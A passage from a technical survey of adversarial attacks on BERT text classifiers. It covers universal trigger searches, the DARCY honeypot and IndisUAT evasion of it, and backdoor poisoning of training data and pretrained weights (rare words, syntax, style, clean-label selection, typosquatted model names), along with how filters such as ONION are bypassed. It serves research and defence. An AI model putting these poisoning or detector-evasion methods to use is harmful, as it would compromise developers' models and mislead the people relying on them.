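Yoo and colleagues tested this weakness by continuing the attack until BERT gave the wrong label a probability of more than 90%. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary text. For density estimation on IMDB, the AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% against TextFooler and from 95.2% to 92.4% against PWWS. Adjusting BERT with 80 attacks the defender had caught earlier raised the AUC to 95.6% against TextFooler and 94.2% against PWWS. The extra edits also made the attacks slightly easier for frequency-guided substitution to catch, which supports using the two filters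 together.

This attacker knew only the general idea behind the filter. Yoo and colleagues concede that someone with the model's parameters could easily get past it by optimising the density score. They approximated such an attacker by pushing the wrong label's probability above 99%. The resulting texts evaded the filter but had more grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals. Optimising the density score directly might not damage the text as much.

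Mozes and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which the attacks could only use substitutes as common as the original words. This left the attacks with fewer candidates and made them much less effective. It is still unknown whether the filter would catch the attacks that succeeded, but it at least forces an informed attacker to give up many options.

The other filters faced less direct tests. Pruthi and colleagues searched all the permitted single misspellings, so another attack of the same kind could hardly do better. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested DiffuseDef with two white-box attacks that use the defended model's gradients. Its accuracy on IMDB was 50.3% under one and 28.2% under the other, compared with 82.1% under TextFooler. DiffuseDef resists black-box attacks partly because its random noise changes the probabilities from one query to the next, which makes it harder to rank the words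 by importance. An attacker who expected this could submit each version of the text several times and average the probabilities.

RTD-Guard has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run every candidate through it and keep only those that it does not mark as replaced. The reported detection rates of 96% to 100% therefore apply to attackers who ignore the filter.

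### When attacks are rare

Even an excellent detection rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of texts are attacks, and the filter has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, the share of its flags that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If one text in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter flags 90% of attacks and 5% of clean texts, 1.8% of the flagged texts are attacks. Catching every attack would raise this share to 2.0%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1%, while still catching 90% of attacks, would raise it to 47%.

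Most published detection rates assume a false positive rate of 10%, at which even RTD-Guard would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught. Mozes and colleagues also tested frequency-guided substitution at stricter false positive rates of 1% and 5%, where it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on IMDB, depending on the attack and the setting. Even with 90% detection and 1% false positives, only 8% of flagged texts would be attacks.

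Testing on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary texts can hide this problem. When Yoo and colleagues instead used about nine ordinary reviews for each attack, density estimation still caught 98.8% of strict TextFooler attacks on IMDB. But its F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, which implies that false alarms rose from about 9% of all flags to 41%. Real traffic also includes attacks that fail to change the label. When Yoo and colleagues included these, detection dropped sharply for BAE and strict TextFooler, partly because some failed attempts were almost identical to the original text.

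The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does with flagged texts. Yoo and colleagues argue that a company measuring customer opinion should discard attacks even if it could recover their original labels, because they don't come from real customers. But at a false positive rate of 10%, the company would also discard a tenth of the genuine reviews, which could bias the results if the filter flags some kinds of writing more than others. Repairing every text avoids this loss, and with frequency-guided substitution it lowered accuracy on IMDB by only 0.2 points. A service could also send flagged texts to a slower but more robust classifier, so a false alarm would add some computing time but wouldn't remove a genuine review.

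## Universal triggers: attack experiments and the honeypot defence

Unlike a rewritten text, a universal trigger is a fixed phrase that attackers can reuse on almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, showed how to find such phrases from a model's gradients. They attacked older classifiers, and later results for BERT are much more mixed.

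### Searching for the phrase

Write t for a text from the dataset T, a for the trigger, f for the classifier, L for the loss and ỹ for the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the trigger that solves

min_a E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(a; t)) ]

where "a; t" is the text with the trigger in front of it. The loss here measures the error on the attacker's label, so a low loss means that the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. The average E runs over many texts, which is what makes the trigger universal.

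The search starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the". It adds this phrase to a batch of texts, for instance positive film reviews, and computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the trigger, averaged over the batch. Let e_i be the vector of the word now in position i, and g_i the averaged gradient there. The best replacement is the word in the vocabulary whose vector e′ gives the lowest value of

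(e′ − e_i) · g_i

White-box rewriting attacks use the same estimate, but with the gradient for a single text.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the", "film" and "tapping", and the batch holds two positive reviews that the attacker wants the classifier to call negative. The trigger is one word long, currently "the". The gradient is (1.0, 0.4) for the first review and (0.2, −1.0) for the second, so the average is (0.6, −0.3).

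| Candidate | Vector | Estimated change in loss, first review | Second review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.04 | +0.44 | −0.30 |
| tapping | (−0.6, 0.5) | −0.40 | −0.62 | −0.51 |

The search picks "tapping" because it pushes both reviews towards "negative" and has the lowest average. "Film" would work better against the first review alone, but it would make the second look more positive.

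With a real vocabulary, this step takes one dot product per word, which is less computation than running the classifier once. In their sentiment attack, Wallace and colleagues ran the 20 most promising words through the model and kept the one with the lowest actual loss. The search then moves to the next position, and later to the next batch.

For positive reviews from SST, the dataset of film-review sentences from which SST-2 is derived, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of every review cut the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, the search returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. In the positive-to-negative attack, accuracy was 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

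The model attacked in these tests was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. Wallace and colleagues also attacked two models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Both were built around attention between the two sentences and, like the LSTM, did not use BERT. Adding the single word "nobody" to the second sentence reduced both models' accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to less than 0.2%. The accuracy of a third model, which had not been used in the search for trigger words, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

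In the sentiment attacks, a word list kept opinion words out of the trigger. Without the list, the search could add "awful" to a positive review, and a reader might agree that the review had become less positive.

### Why odd words work

Wallace and colleagues trace the SNLI triggers to dataset artefacts, meaning words that happen to go with one label in the training data although they don't determine it. They measure the link between a word and a label by pointwise mutual information:

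PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

The PMI is zero when the word and the label occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. Suppose a word appears in 0.3% of pairs, and a third of all pairs are contradictions. By chance, 0.1% of pairs would be contradictions containing the word. If the real figure is 0.27%, the PMI is log 2.7, or about 1.

"Nobody" has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the "contradiction" label of any word in SNLI, and most of the other words that pushed pairs towards "contradiction" rank in the top 2%. People wrote SNLI's second sentences on request, and an easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there. The classifier then learns to treat "nobody" as evidence of a contradiction, whatever the first sentence describes.

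Wallace and colleagues also found triggers without a gradient search, by choosing words with a high PMI for "contradiction" and putting them in front of the second sentence. "No" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need access to the model.

Contradiction pairs were much harder to flip, and accuracy on them fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on words shared between the two sentences to predict "entailment", and a fixed trigger cannot supply the right shared words for each pair.

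If the weakness is in the data, any model trained on it, including BERT, may acquire it. This would explain why triggers transfer so well between models on SNLI. The evidence is weaker for sentiment, where Wallace and colleagues did not run the PMI analysis and a trigger word like "zoning" has no obvious connection to a bad film.

### Fluent triggers, and the first tests on BERT

A filter that looks for rare words would easily catch a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that the words in this phrase have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

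One attack searches for trigger phrases that read more like English. It uses a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The attack adjusts the vector to raise the classifier's loss, but keeps it within a fixed distance of its starting point because the generator produces worse text when the vector moves too far. After 256 runs, the attack picks the phrase that best balances low classifier accuracy with fluency, as scored by the language model GPT-2.

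The trigger "combined energy efficiency" cut the accuracy of an LSTM trained on SST from 82.6% to 20.0% on negative reviews. Wallace and colleagues' method cut it to 9.1% with three words, so fluency made the attack somewhat weaker. Song and colleagues also did much of the damage without gradients, by generating 256 random word sequences of the same length and keeping the most harmful one, which cut accuracy to 32.8%. These older classifiers were so easy to mislead that results against them are weak evidence about BERT.

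Song and colleagues then tested the LSTM triggers on a BERT classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% to about 79% on positive reviews and from 91.2% to about 40% on negative ones. The attacker needs no access to BERT and only has to train a small network on similar reviews. The paper gives no results for triggers found by searching on BERT itself, which would probably do more harm.

An added phrase has one advantage over a rewrite, because every word of the original text stays in place. As long as the phrase expresses no opinion of its own, a reader should still give the text its old label. Song and colleagues did not test this. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk only how natural the texts looked, with five judgements for each item:

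| Text shown | Result |
|---|---|
| Fluent trigger beside an older-style trigger | 77.8% found the fluent one more natural, 10.9% the older one |
| The same, with each trigger attached to a text | 61.2% and 21.7% |
| Text with a fluent trigger, shown alone | 44.3% judged it natural |
| Text with an older-style trigger, shown alone | 22.8% judged it natural |
| Unaltered text, shown alone | 83.1% judged it natural |

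The fluent triggers are harder to spot, but the workers still called the resulting text unnatural in half of their judgements. They earned one cent per judgement, which may have encouraged hasty answers.

*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stronger attack and, for comparison, also tests ordinary triggers searched directly on BERT. The ordinary triggers reduced BERT's accuracy from 81.1% to 64.4% on the short film reviews of MR, and from 93.1% to 85.4% on SJ, a set of sentences that are either subjective or objective. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 53.3% on AG News and from 80.2% to 0% on SST. The recurrent and convolutional networks in the same table ended below 9% on every dataset.

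BERT's accuracy therefore fell by between 8 and 80 points. MR and SST both consist of short texts from film reviews, so the type of text is unlikely to explain why BERT kept most of its accuracy on one and none on the other.

The models may be part of the explanation, since the table's caption calls them "DARCY-protected". DARCY is a defence that deliberately trains a classifier to respond to certain trigger words. If the search found one of those words on SST, the defence would produce 0% accuracy by design. BERT's clean accuracy of 80.2% is also very low for SST, where fine-tuned BERT usually exceeds 90%. These results show that BERT can fail completely under a universal trigger, but they are poor evidence of how an ordinary BERT classifier would perform.

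### How DARCY sets its traps

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) borrows the honeypot from computer security, where defenders set up an attractive fake target and watch who attacks it. Attackers search for triggers by following the gradient towards the words that most reliably produce their chosen label. DARCY plants such words in the classifier before any attack, in effect installing a backdoor, and then checks incoming texts for signs of them.

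The defence has three steps:

1. **Search.** DARCY trains the classifier briefly and finds the centre of each class in the vectors of the last layer. To protect the label "positive", it tries a random sample of words on negative texts and picks the word that moves their vectors farthest from the centre of the negative class. This word becomes a trapdoor. Further trapdoors for the same label have to lie close to the existing ones in vector space, and trapdoors for different labels have to lie far apart.
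2. **Injection.** It adds the trapdoors to a share of the negative texts, labels the results "positive", and trains the classifier on these together with the ordinary data. The total loss is the loss on ordinary texts plus γ times the loss on trapdoor texts, where γ sets how strongly the classifier learns the traps.
3. **Detection.** A second, small network learns to tell ordinary texts from trapdoor texts by the vectors of the classifier's last layer.

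In the paper's example, the trapdoor for "positive" is "queen gambit". The training set includes negative reviews that begin with this phrase but are labelled positive. An attacker who later searches for a phrase that makes the classifier label negative reviews as positive should find "queen gambit" or something close to it. Because the search may end at a near match, the detector examines vectors instead of looking for the exact words.

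Planting the traps takes little time. Finding five trapdoors per label took 14 seconds on MR and 96 seconds on AG News, and training the detector took 2 seconds on MR and 69 seconds on AG News. With the traps in place, BERT's F1 on ordinary texts stayed within about a point of its usual value.

General-purpose filters did badly against the same triggers. On BERT, the spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues was barely better than chance at separating attacked texts from ordinary ones, since the trigger words are usually spelt correctly. A filter that flags texts the classifier is unsure about had an AUC of 21% to 38%, where 50% is chance. The triggers evidently made BERT more confident than it was on ordinary texts, so the filter tended to flag ordinary texts instead of attacked ones.

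Le and colleagues also tested the attack and the defence on a fake-news detector, a convolutional network with 75% accuracy. Adding the same three tokens to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. When 78 people rated the articles' readability from 1 to 10, the trigger lowered the average by at most 0.7. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of these attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether a BERT detector would fail as badly.

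### Detection rates by what the attacker knows

Le and colleagues describe six kinds of attacker. A "novice" can read the classifier's parameters but doesn't know about the trapdoors. An "advanced" attacker doesn't know about them either, but skips the 20 most promising words at each step of the search, in case the strongest triggers are bait.

The table gives the share of attacks on BERT that each detector caught. Self-attack is a simpler baseline in which the defender runs the trigger search several times on their own classifier and trains a detector on the triggers it finds, without planting anything.

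| Dataset | Attacker | One trapdoor per label | Five trapdoors | Self-attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Novice | 84.0% | 100% | 87.5% | About 4% |
| MR | Advanced | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% | About 4% |
| SJ | Novice | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | About 6% |
| SJ | Advanced | 41.0% | 100% | 94.0% | About 6% |
| SST | Novice | 83.6% | 100% | 65.7% | About 1.6% |
| SST | Advanced | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% | About 1.6% |
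| AG News | Novice | 78.7% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| AG News | Advanced | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.1% |

A single trapdoor offers little protection once the attacker skips the obvious words. On SST, it then caught 1.6% of attacks, the same rate at which it flagged ordinary texts. Five trapdoors worked much better, because an attacker who avoids one is likely to run into another.

Self-attack beat five trapdoors on AG News against the novice and on MR against the advanced attacker. It also beat a single trapdoor in six of the eight rows. These are strong results for a method that leaves the classifier unchanged, and a defender reluctant to plant backdoors in a working system could reasonably start with it. SST has many triggers, and the defender's own searches don't find them all, which may explain self-attack's weak result there against the novice. The figures are averages over as few as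 three runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

If one text in 1,000 carries a trigger, a honeypot defence with five trapdoors would produce flags that are about half false positives on AG News, but about 59 in 60 false positives on SJ.

An "adaptive" attacker knows that trapdoors exist but not which words they are. The attacker runs the trigger search several times, treats the resulting phrases as likely trapdoors, trains a copy of the detector on them, and then looks for triggers that the copy misses. With one trapdoor per label, this attack reduced the detection rate to nearly zero. With more than five, the rate was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it exceeded 98%. Le and colleagues explain that repeated searches find the same few trapdoors, so the attacker never learns about the rest.

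When the adaptive attacker also skipped the top ten words, detection fell by up to 20 points with five or fewer trapdoors, and hardly at all with 15. BERT was less vulnerable to this attack than the convolutional network.

The "oracle" attacker has access to both the detector and the classifier, so it can search directly for triggers that the detector accepts. Le and colleagues report that detection then fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors, and conclude that access to the detector is the key to defeating a honeypot.

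### IndisUAT

The attack that Peng and colleagues propose, IndisUAT, looks for triggers that still change the classifier's label but leave the text looking ordinary to DARCY's detector. These are their results for BERT with five trapdoors per label:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary trigger | Accuracy, IndisUAT | Attacks and ordinary texts flagged, ordinary trigger | Attacks and ordinary texts flagged, IndisUAT |
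|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 64.4% | 15.5% | 91.7% and 13.0% | 49.8% and 30.5% |
| SJ | 85.4% | 49.3% | 85.0% and 26.5% | 57.6% and 56.9% |
| SST | 0% | 0% | 89.4% and 1.6% | 100% and 100% |
| AG News | 53.3% | 62.7% | 91.1% and 27.5% | 32.4% and 13.1% |

On SJ, the detector flagged 57.6% of the attacks and 56.9% of the ordinary texts, so a flag barely helped to tell them apart. On MR and AG News, the gap between the two rates was 19 points, so the detector was still somewhat useful. BERT was more accurate under IndisUAT than under an ordinary trigger on AG News, so evading the detector did not always make the attack stronger.

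The defence failed on SST because the detector flagged every ordinary review as well as every attack. Peng and colleagues write that IndisUAT lowered BERT's detection rate by at least 27.4 points on all datasets, but on SST the rate rose from 89.4% to 100%, so the failure is visible only in the false alarms.

In the table, the false positive rate on SST jumps from 1.6% to 100% between the two tests. Ordinary reviews are the same whichever attack is being tested, so a fixed detector should flag the same share of them each time. The threshold or the detector itself must have changed between the tests, or one of the figures is wrong. The detection figures for ordinary triggers on SST also match, to the decimal, those that Le and colleagues had published for the advanced attacker, so they may have come from the older paper instead of a new run.

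IndisUAT's published algorithm takes both the classifier and DARCY's detector as inputs. It proposes candidate triggers with a gradient method and uses the detector's output to judge each one, although Peng and colleagues call it a black-box attack that needs no gradients from the target. The DARCY paper calls this kind of attacker an oracle, and Le and colleagues had already reported there that the defence fails against it. IndisUAT therefore confirms a known weakness and measures it, but doesn't show that someone who can only submit texts to a service could get past the detector.

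Adding more trapdoors does not seem to solve the problem. With 20 per label, IndisUAT still cut BERT's accuracy by about 38 points on both MR and SJ, and cut the detection rate by 53 points on MR and 32 on SJ. Extra trapdoors can also damage the classifier, since it learns something false from each one. With 50, the convolutional network's accuracy dropped by about 35 points.

### Adversarial training and retraining on triggers

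The usual adversarial training methods slightly shift the word vectors of a text. They never add words, so there is no strong reason to expect them to stop a trigger. Peng and colleagues tested three of these methods on BERT, namely PGD, FreeLB and FreeAT. Much like FreeLB, FreeAT saves computation by reusing passes.

| Training of BERT | SJ, clean | SJ, IndisUAT | AG News, clean | AG News, IndisUAT |
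|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 48.8% | 88.7% | 32.9% |
| PGD | 94.5% | 43.8% | 88.8% | 44.6% |
| FreeAT | 94.9% | 42.7% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
| FreeLB | 94.9% | 44.1% | 87.5% | 19.4% |

On SJ, BERT did slightly worse with all three methods than with ordinary training. On AG News, FreeAT raised accuracy by 26 points and FreeLB lowered it by 14. It is unclear how reliable these differences are, because the paper gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under IndisUAT as 32.9% in this comparison and 62.7% in the DARCY table. The paper does not explain this gap, which is larger than the effect of any of the three methods.

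A more direct remedy is to train on the triggers themselves. Researchers have tried this for longer with images, where an attacker can add one fixed pattern to every picture. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that retraining on patterns computed in advance helps only marginally, probably because the model learns to resist only those patterns. Computing new patterns throughout training works better, but one such method takes 20 times as much computation as normal training.

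In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply repeated adversarial training to text. They train a sentiment classifier on SST, search for triggers, add these to the training reviews with the correct labels, and train again. They repeat this cycle 100 times, which takes about two hours in total. Their abstract reports that accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%.

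The 12% starting point is uncertain, because the paper's table of defence results shows accuracy under attack rising from 3.0% to 48.8%. The 12% matches a separate experiment with the more fluent triggers that the paper also introduces. The gain is large either way, but the retrained classifier still gets about half of the attacked reviews wrong.

The larger problem is that Arockiaraj and colleagues measure accuracy only on the reviews whose label the attack tries to flip, which in this test are the negative ones. A classifier that answered "negative" to everything would score 100%, with or without a trigger. The retraining pushes the model towards that behaviour, because it teaches the model to answer "negative" even when a review opens with praise. The reported clean accuracy, which rose from 82.5% to 83.9%, also leaves out positive reviews. Without results for those reviews, readers cannot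 tell how much of the gain is robustness and how much is a bias towards "negative".

The classifier is almost certainly not BERT. The paper doesn't name it, but the attack builds on the code that Wallace and colleagues released for their LSTM and attention models. Some of the printed reviews also have a placeholder where a rare word should be, which is typical of a model with a whole-word vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser would normally split the word into pieces. The result is recent, but it isn't direct evidence of how retraining would work on BERT.

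A classifier's mistakes on these triggers are also easier to excuse than its mistakes on the older ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues dropped the rule against opinion words, and their method found "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. A person who reads the first phrase in front of a favourable review might well hesitate over the label. Even adding "bad bad bad" to the start of positive reviews, with no search, cut accuracy from 91.0% to 37.8%. This shows that the classifier gives too much weight to a few strong words, which is a real fault but less surprising than being swayed by "zoning tapping fiennes".

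### How much the attacker should know

DARCY's abstract reports detection of up to 99% of attacks, with false positives under 2% in most cases. BERT with five trapdoors achieves similar figures against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but the same setup fails against one who can inspect the detector. A detection rate therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker knew, and the most useful rate is the one measured against the best-informed attacker the defender has to expect.

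For this reason, security researchers treat adaptive attacks as the standard test of a defence. Zhang and colleagues, writing mainly about images, said in 2021 that, to their knowledge, adversarial training was the only defence that strong white-box attacks had not broken. Le and colleagues went much further than most designers of text filters by testing six kinds of attacker.

Le and colleagues' tests are limited, as any defender's own tests are, because all six attackers use versions of one search algorithm. DARCY works largely because that algorithm keeps returning to the same few trapdoors. The researchers note that attackers had uncovered the trapdoors of an earlier honeypot for images after several attempts, and they leave open whether the algorithm would keep returning to the same trapdoors with other models and datasets.

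The oracle attacker may be realistic even when a company keeps its detector private. A service that visibly rejects flagged messages reveals the detector's decision on every message. An attacker could submit many candidate phrases and learn which ones pass without seeing the detector's parameters. Sending flagged messages to a human reviewer without telling the sender would reveal less.

An attacker can also avoid the trapdoors without knowing that they exist. Song and colleagues found triggers on their own LSTM that cut BERT's accuracy on negative reviews by 51 points. A trapdoor attracts only searches that use the gradients of the model it is planted in, or of a close copy. Le and colleagues tested a black-box attacker who built a copy by querying the protected convolutional network, and on three of the four datasets the copy reproduced the trapdoors to some degree. A separate model trained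 on public reviews would have no trapdoors, and the triggers found on it need not resemble any in the protected model. The published tests of DARCY don't cover this kind of attacker.

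## Planted triggers: poisoning experiments and attempts to remove them

DARCY defends a classifier by planting trigger words in it. An attacker who can tamper with the training data or the pretrained weights a developer downloads can use the same technique to control the classifier's answers.

### Poisoning with a rare word

In the simplest attack, the attacker inserts a rare word such as "cf" into some negative film reviews in the training set and relabels them "positive". The poisoning rate is the share of training texts that the attacker alters.

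A simplified classifier with invented numbers illustrates the effect of training on these texts. It gives each word a score and labels a text "positive" if the scores add up to more than zero. "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" scores −3. The poisoned set contains many such complaints with "cf" in them and a "positive" label. Raising the scores of "drags" and "flat" would fit those labels, but it would cause mistakes on the far more numerous clean reviews that use the same words. Giving "cf" a score of +8 fits the false labels without causing those mistakes. The complaint then scores +5 when it contains "cf", and every text without "cf" keeps its old score.

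BERT can learn the same shortcut, even though it doesn't add up word scores. In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) fine-tuned BERT on poisoned training sets, and again on the same sets without the poisoned texts. They used three types of trigger: five fairly common words, five fluent sentences, and a sentence pattern that opens with a subordinate clause.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, clean training | Clean accuracy, poisoned training | Success rate, clean training | Success rate, poisoned training |
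|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words | 5% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 12.7% | 90.6% |
| SST-2, sentences | 5% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 14.9% | 99.9% |
| SST-2, syntax | 20% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| IMDB, words | 5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 16.7% | 100% |
| AG News, words | 5% | 94.3% | 93.4% | 3.1% | 99.3% |

Poisoning changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the poisoned model was slightly more accurate on IMDB. A developer normally has only one of the two models and so can't compare them, and differences this small can also arise between ordinary training runs.

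Attack success rates are above zero even with clean training because any classifier mislabels some texts. A cleanly trained classifier labels about 13% of the negative SST-2 sentences "positive", so a defence only needs to bring the success rate down to that level.

### Weights that carry the trigger

An attacker can also poison a classifier without touching the developer's data. In Kurita, Michel and Neubig's 2020 weight poisoning attack, the attacker trains the trigger into a model for a similar task and then publishes the pretrained part. A developer downloads it, adds an output layer and fine-tunes it on clean texts.

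Fine-tuning might erase the trigger, so the attack prepares for it. Write g_F for the gradient of the loss on the developer's task, and g_P for the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the trigger works. A small fine-tuning step of size η changes the attacker's loss by roughly

−η (g_P · g_F)

If the product is negative, fine-tuning raises this loss and weakens the trigger. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for negative products, using a stand-in for the developer's data. The attack also modifies the trigger word's vector. The word is rare in the developer's texts, so fine-tuning barely changes this vector.

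However, the attacker has to guess which task the model will be fine-tuned for. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in models for SST-2 and then fine-tuned the models on other datasets. Most of the older attacks stopped working, even on IMDB, which also consists of film reviews. The exception was layer-wise poisoning, which trains the trigger into the lower layers as well.

UOR itself is meant to work on many tasks at once. The attacker proceeds as follows:

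1. They choose several rare words as triggers. A gradient search like the one for universal triggers can improve the choice.
2. They make a copy of a general text collection for each trigger, and insert that trigger three times into every text.
3. They train BERT to give texts with the same trigger nearly the same CLS vector, and to keep the vectors for different triggers apart from each other and from those of clean texts.
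4. They also keep the vectors of clean texts close to those from an unaltered BERT, so that the model remains useful.

The loss for step 3 is

L_p = −E log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

where z_i is the vector of one text, z_p that of another text from the same copy, and the sum runs over all the other texts. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls when texts with the same trigger have similar vectors and all other pairs have different ones.

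Each trigger becomes tied to a label only when a developer fine-tunes the model. The new output layer divides the space of vectors into regions, one per label, and each trigger's cluster falls into one of them. The attacker can then submit texts containing each trigger to see which label it produces. Spreading the clusters out makes it more likely that every label has a trigger.

With gradient-chosen words, three triggers were enough to reach both SST-2 labels with 100% success, and clean accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary BERT. Six triggers covered all four AG News topics. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, 15 triggers reached only about nine with a success rate of at least 90%, compared with about three for the best earlier method.

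Du and colleagues suggest that attackers could get developers to download such a model by giving it a misleading name, like "fasebook/bart" instead of "facebook/bart". They carried out the attack on their own copies, so the experiments don't measure how many developers would download one by mistake.

### Sentence patterns and styles as triggers

A person who reads the training data may notice the inserted word "cf" in hundreds of reviews. The 2021 paper *Hidden Killer* used a sentence pattern as the trigger instead. The attacker paraphrases the chosen texts to begin with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma and the main clause. "The film drags although the cast tries hard" might become "Although the cast tries hard, the film drags". Each poisoned text can then contain only ordinary words in a normal order.

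The table above suggests that these paraphrases usually preserve the opinion. BERT trained on clean texts labelled 12.5% of the negative paraphrases positive, about the same share as for negative sentences with an inserted word. The 96.5% success rate after poisoning therefore comes almost entirely from the poisoned training data.

A writing style can also serve as a trigger. For example, an attacker might have a language model rewrite complaints in the style of the Bible and label them "positive". Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on BERT in *BadLLM-TG*, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The attack succeeded on 70.1% of SST-2 texts and 99.8% of AG News texts, with clean accuracies of 91.4% and 94.2%. A style is less well defined than a word, and the short film-review sentences in SST-2 may leave too little room to express one.

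### Poisoned texts with correct labels

All these attacks leave false labels behind, so a complaint labelled "positive" may expose the attack. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to texts that already have the label the attacker wants, but the model learns less from such texts. The classifier already labels a review full of praise as positive, so "cf" does nothing to reduce the loss.

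In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) propose choosing texts that are hard for the classifier. The attacker fine-tunes their own BERT on the training set, uses it to calculate the probability of the target label for every text that has that label, and inserts the trigger into those with the lowest probabilities. If the model would classify a positive review as negative, the trigger supplies the missing evidence for the positive label, so training gives the trigger more weight.

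The experiments used BERT with a poisoning rate of 2%, which is 450 reviews for IMDB and 138 sentences for SST-2. The word triggers were "cf" and four similar fragments, and the sentence trigger was a phrase such as "I watched this movie".

| Trigger | IMDB, random texts | IMDB, hardest texts | SST-2, random texts | SST-2, hardest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 6.5% | 93.9% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
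| Sentence | 10.0% | 62.0% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Biblical style | 81.7% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| Syntax | 40.7% | 95.3% | 36.3% | 55.3% |

The clean accuracy of these models was between 89.5% and 92.9%, while BERT trained without poison scored 93.0% on IMDB and 90.7% on SST-2.

Choosing hard texts made a large difference on IMDB and a much smaller one on SST-2. The lower rates for style and syntax may also overstate the attack's effect, because a classifier with no planted trigger mislabels some paraphrases anyway. Kirci and Gursoy do not report how often this happens, but in Jin, Wang and Shang's experiments the rate was 12.5% for syntax on SST-2.

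Over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the average success rate rose from 42% with random texts to 68% with the hardest ones. But training seems to have failed in six of the random runs. The attack never succeeded in these runs, and clean accuracy was either 49.9% on SST-2, which is chance level, or 86.0% on a hate-speech dataset, which suggests the model gave every text the same label. Without those six combinations, the gain shrinks from about 25 points to about 20.

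The method also compares well with BITE, a more elaborate clean-label attack, on IMDB but not on hate speech. Against BERT on IMDB, the four triggers in hard texts succeeded 87.6% of the time on average, compared with 76.2% for BITE. On hate speech, the success rate was 63.6%, compared with 84.8% for BITE.

An attacker who uses this method must read the whole training set, or at least all the texts with the target label, and choose which texts to alter. Someone who can only post new reviews on a site from which the developer later collects data has less control.

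### Looking for the odd word

If the developer can't trust the model, a filter can examine each text before the classifier's answer is used. ONION, published in 2021, searches for words that do not fit their surroundings. It relies on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model, here GPT-2, finds a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(word | earlier words) )

ONION removes each word in turn. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i the perplexity without word i, that word's suspicion score is

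f_i = p₀ − p_i

A high score means the text reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and gives the remaining text to the classifier.

Take "The cf plot drags and the jokes fall flat", with an invented perplexity of 420 and a threshold of 100. The other perplexities are invented too:

| Removed word | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 95 | 325 |
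| flat | 400 | 20 |
| and | 430 | −10 |
| plot | 510 | −90 |

ONION deletes "cf", and the classifier labels the remaining complaint negative. ONION has to calculate ten perplexities for a nine-word text, so long texts are slow to process.

A trigger sentence gets past this test because its words fit together. If the attacker adds "I watched this movie", deleting "watched" makes the text read worse, so the word gets a negative score. A syntax trigger also gets past the test, because it has no added word to delete.

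Inserting several trigger words can also defeat ONION. For example, if an attacker puts "cf" in three places, raising the perplexity to 900, and removing any one copy lowers it only to 840, each copy scores 60 and stays in the text. Removing one copy could still lower the perplexity considerably, though, because perplexity is an average over words. Even then, repetition helps the attacker. If ONION removes each copy 83% of the time, independently of the others, it removes all three from only 57% of texts.

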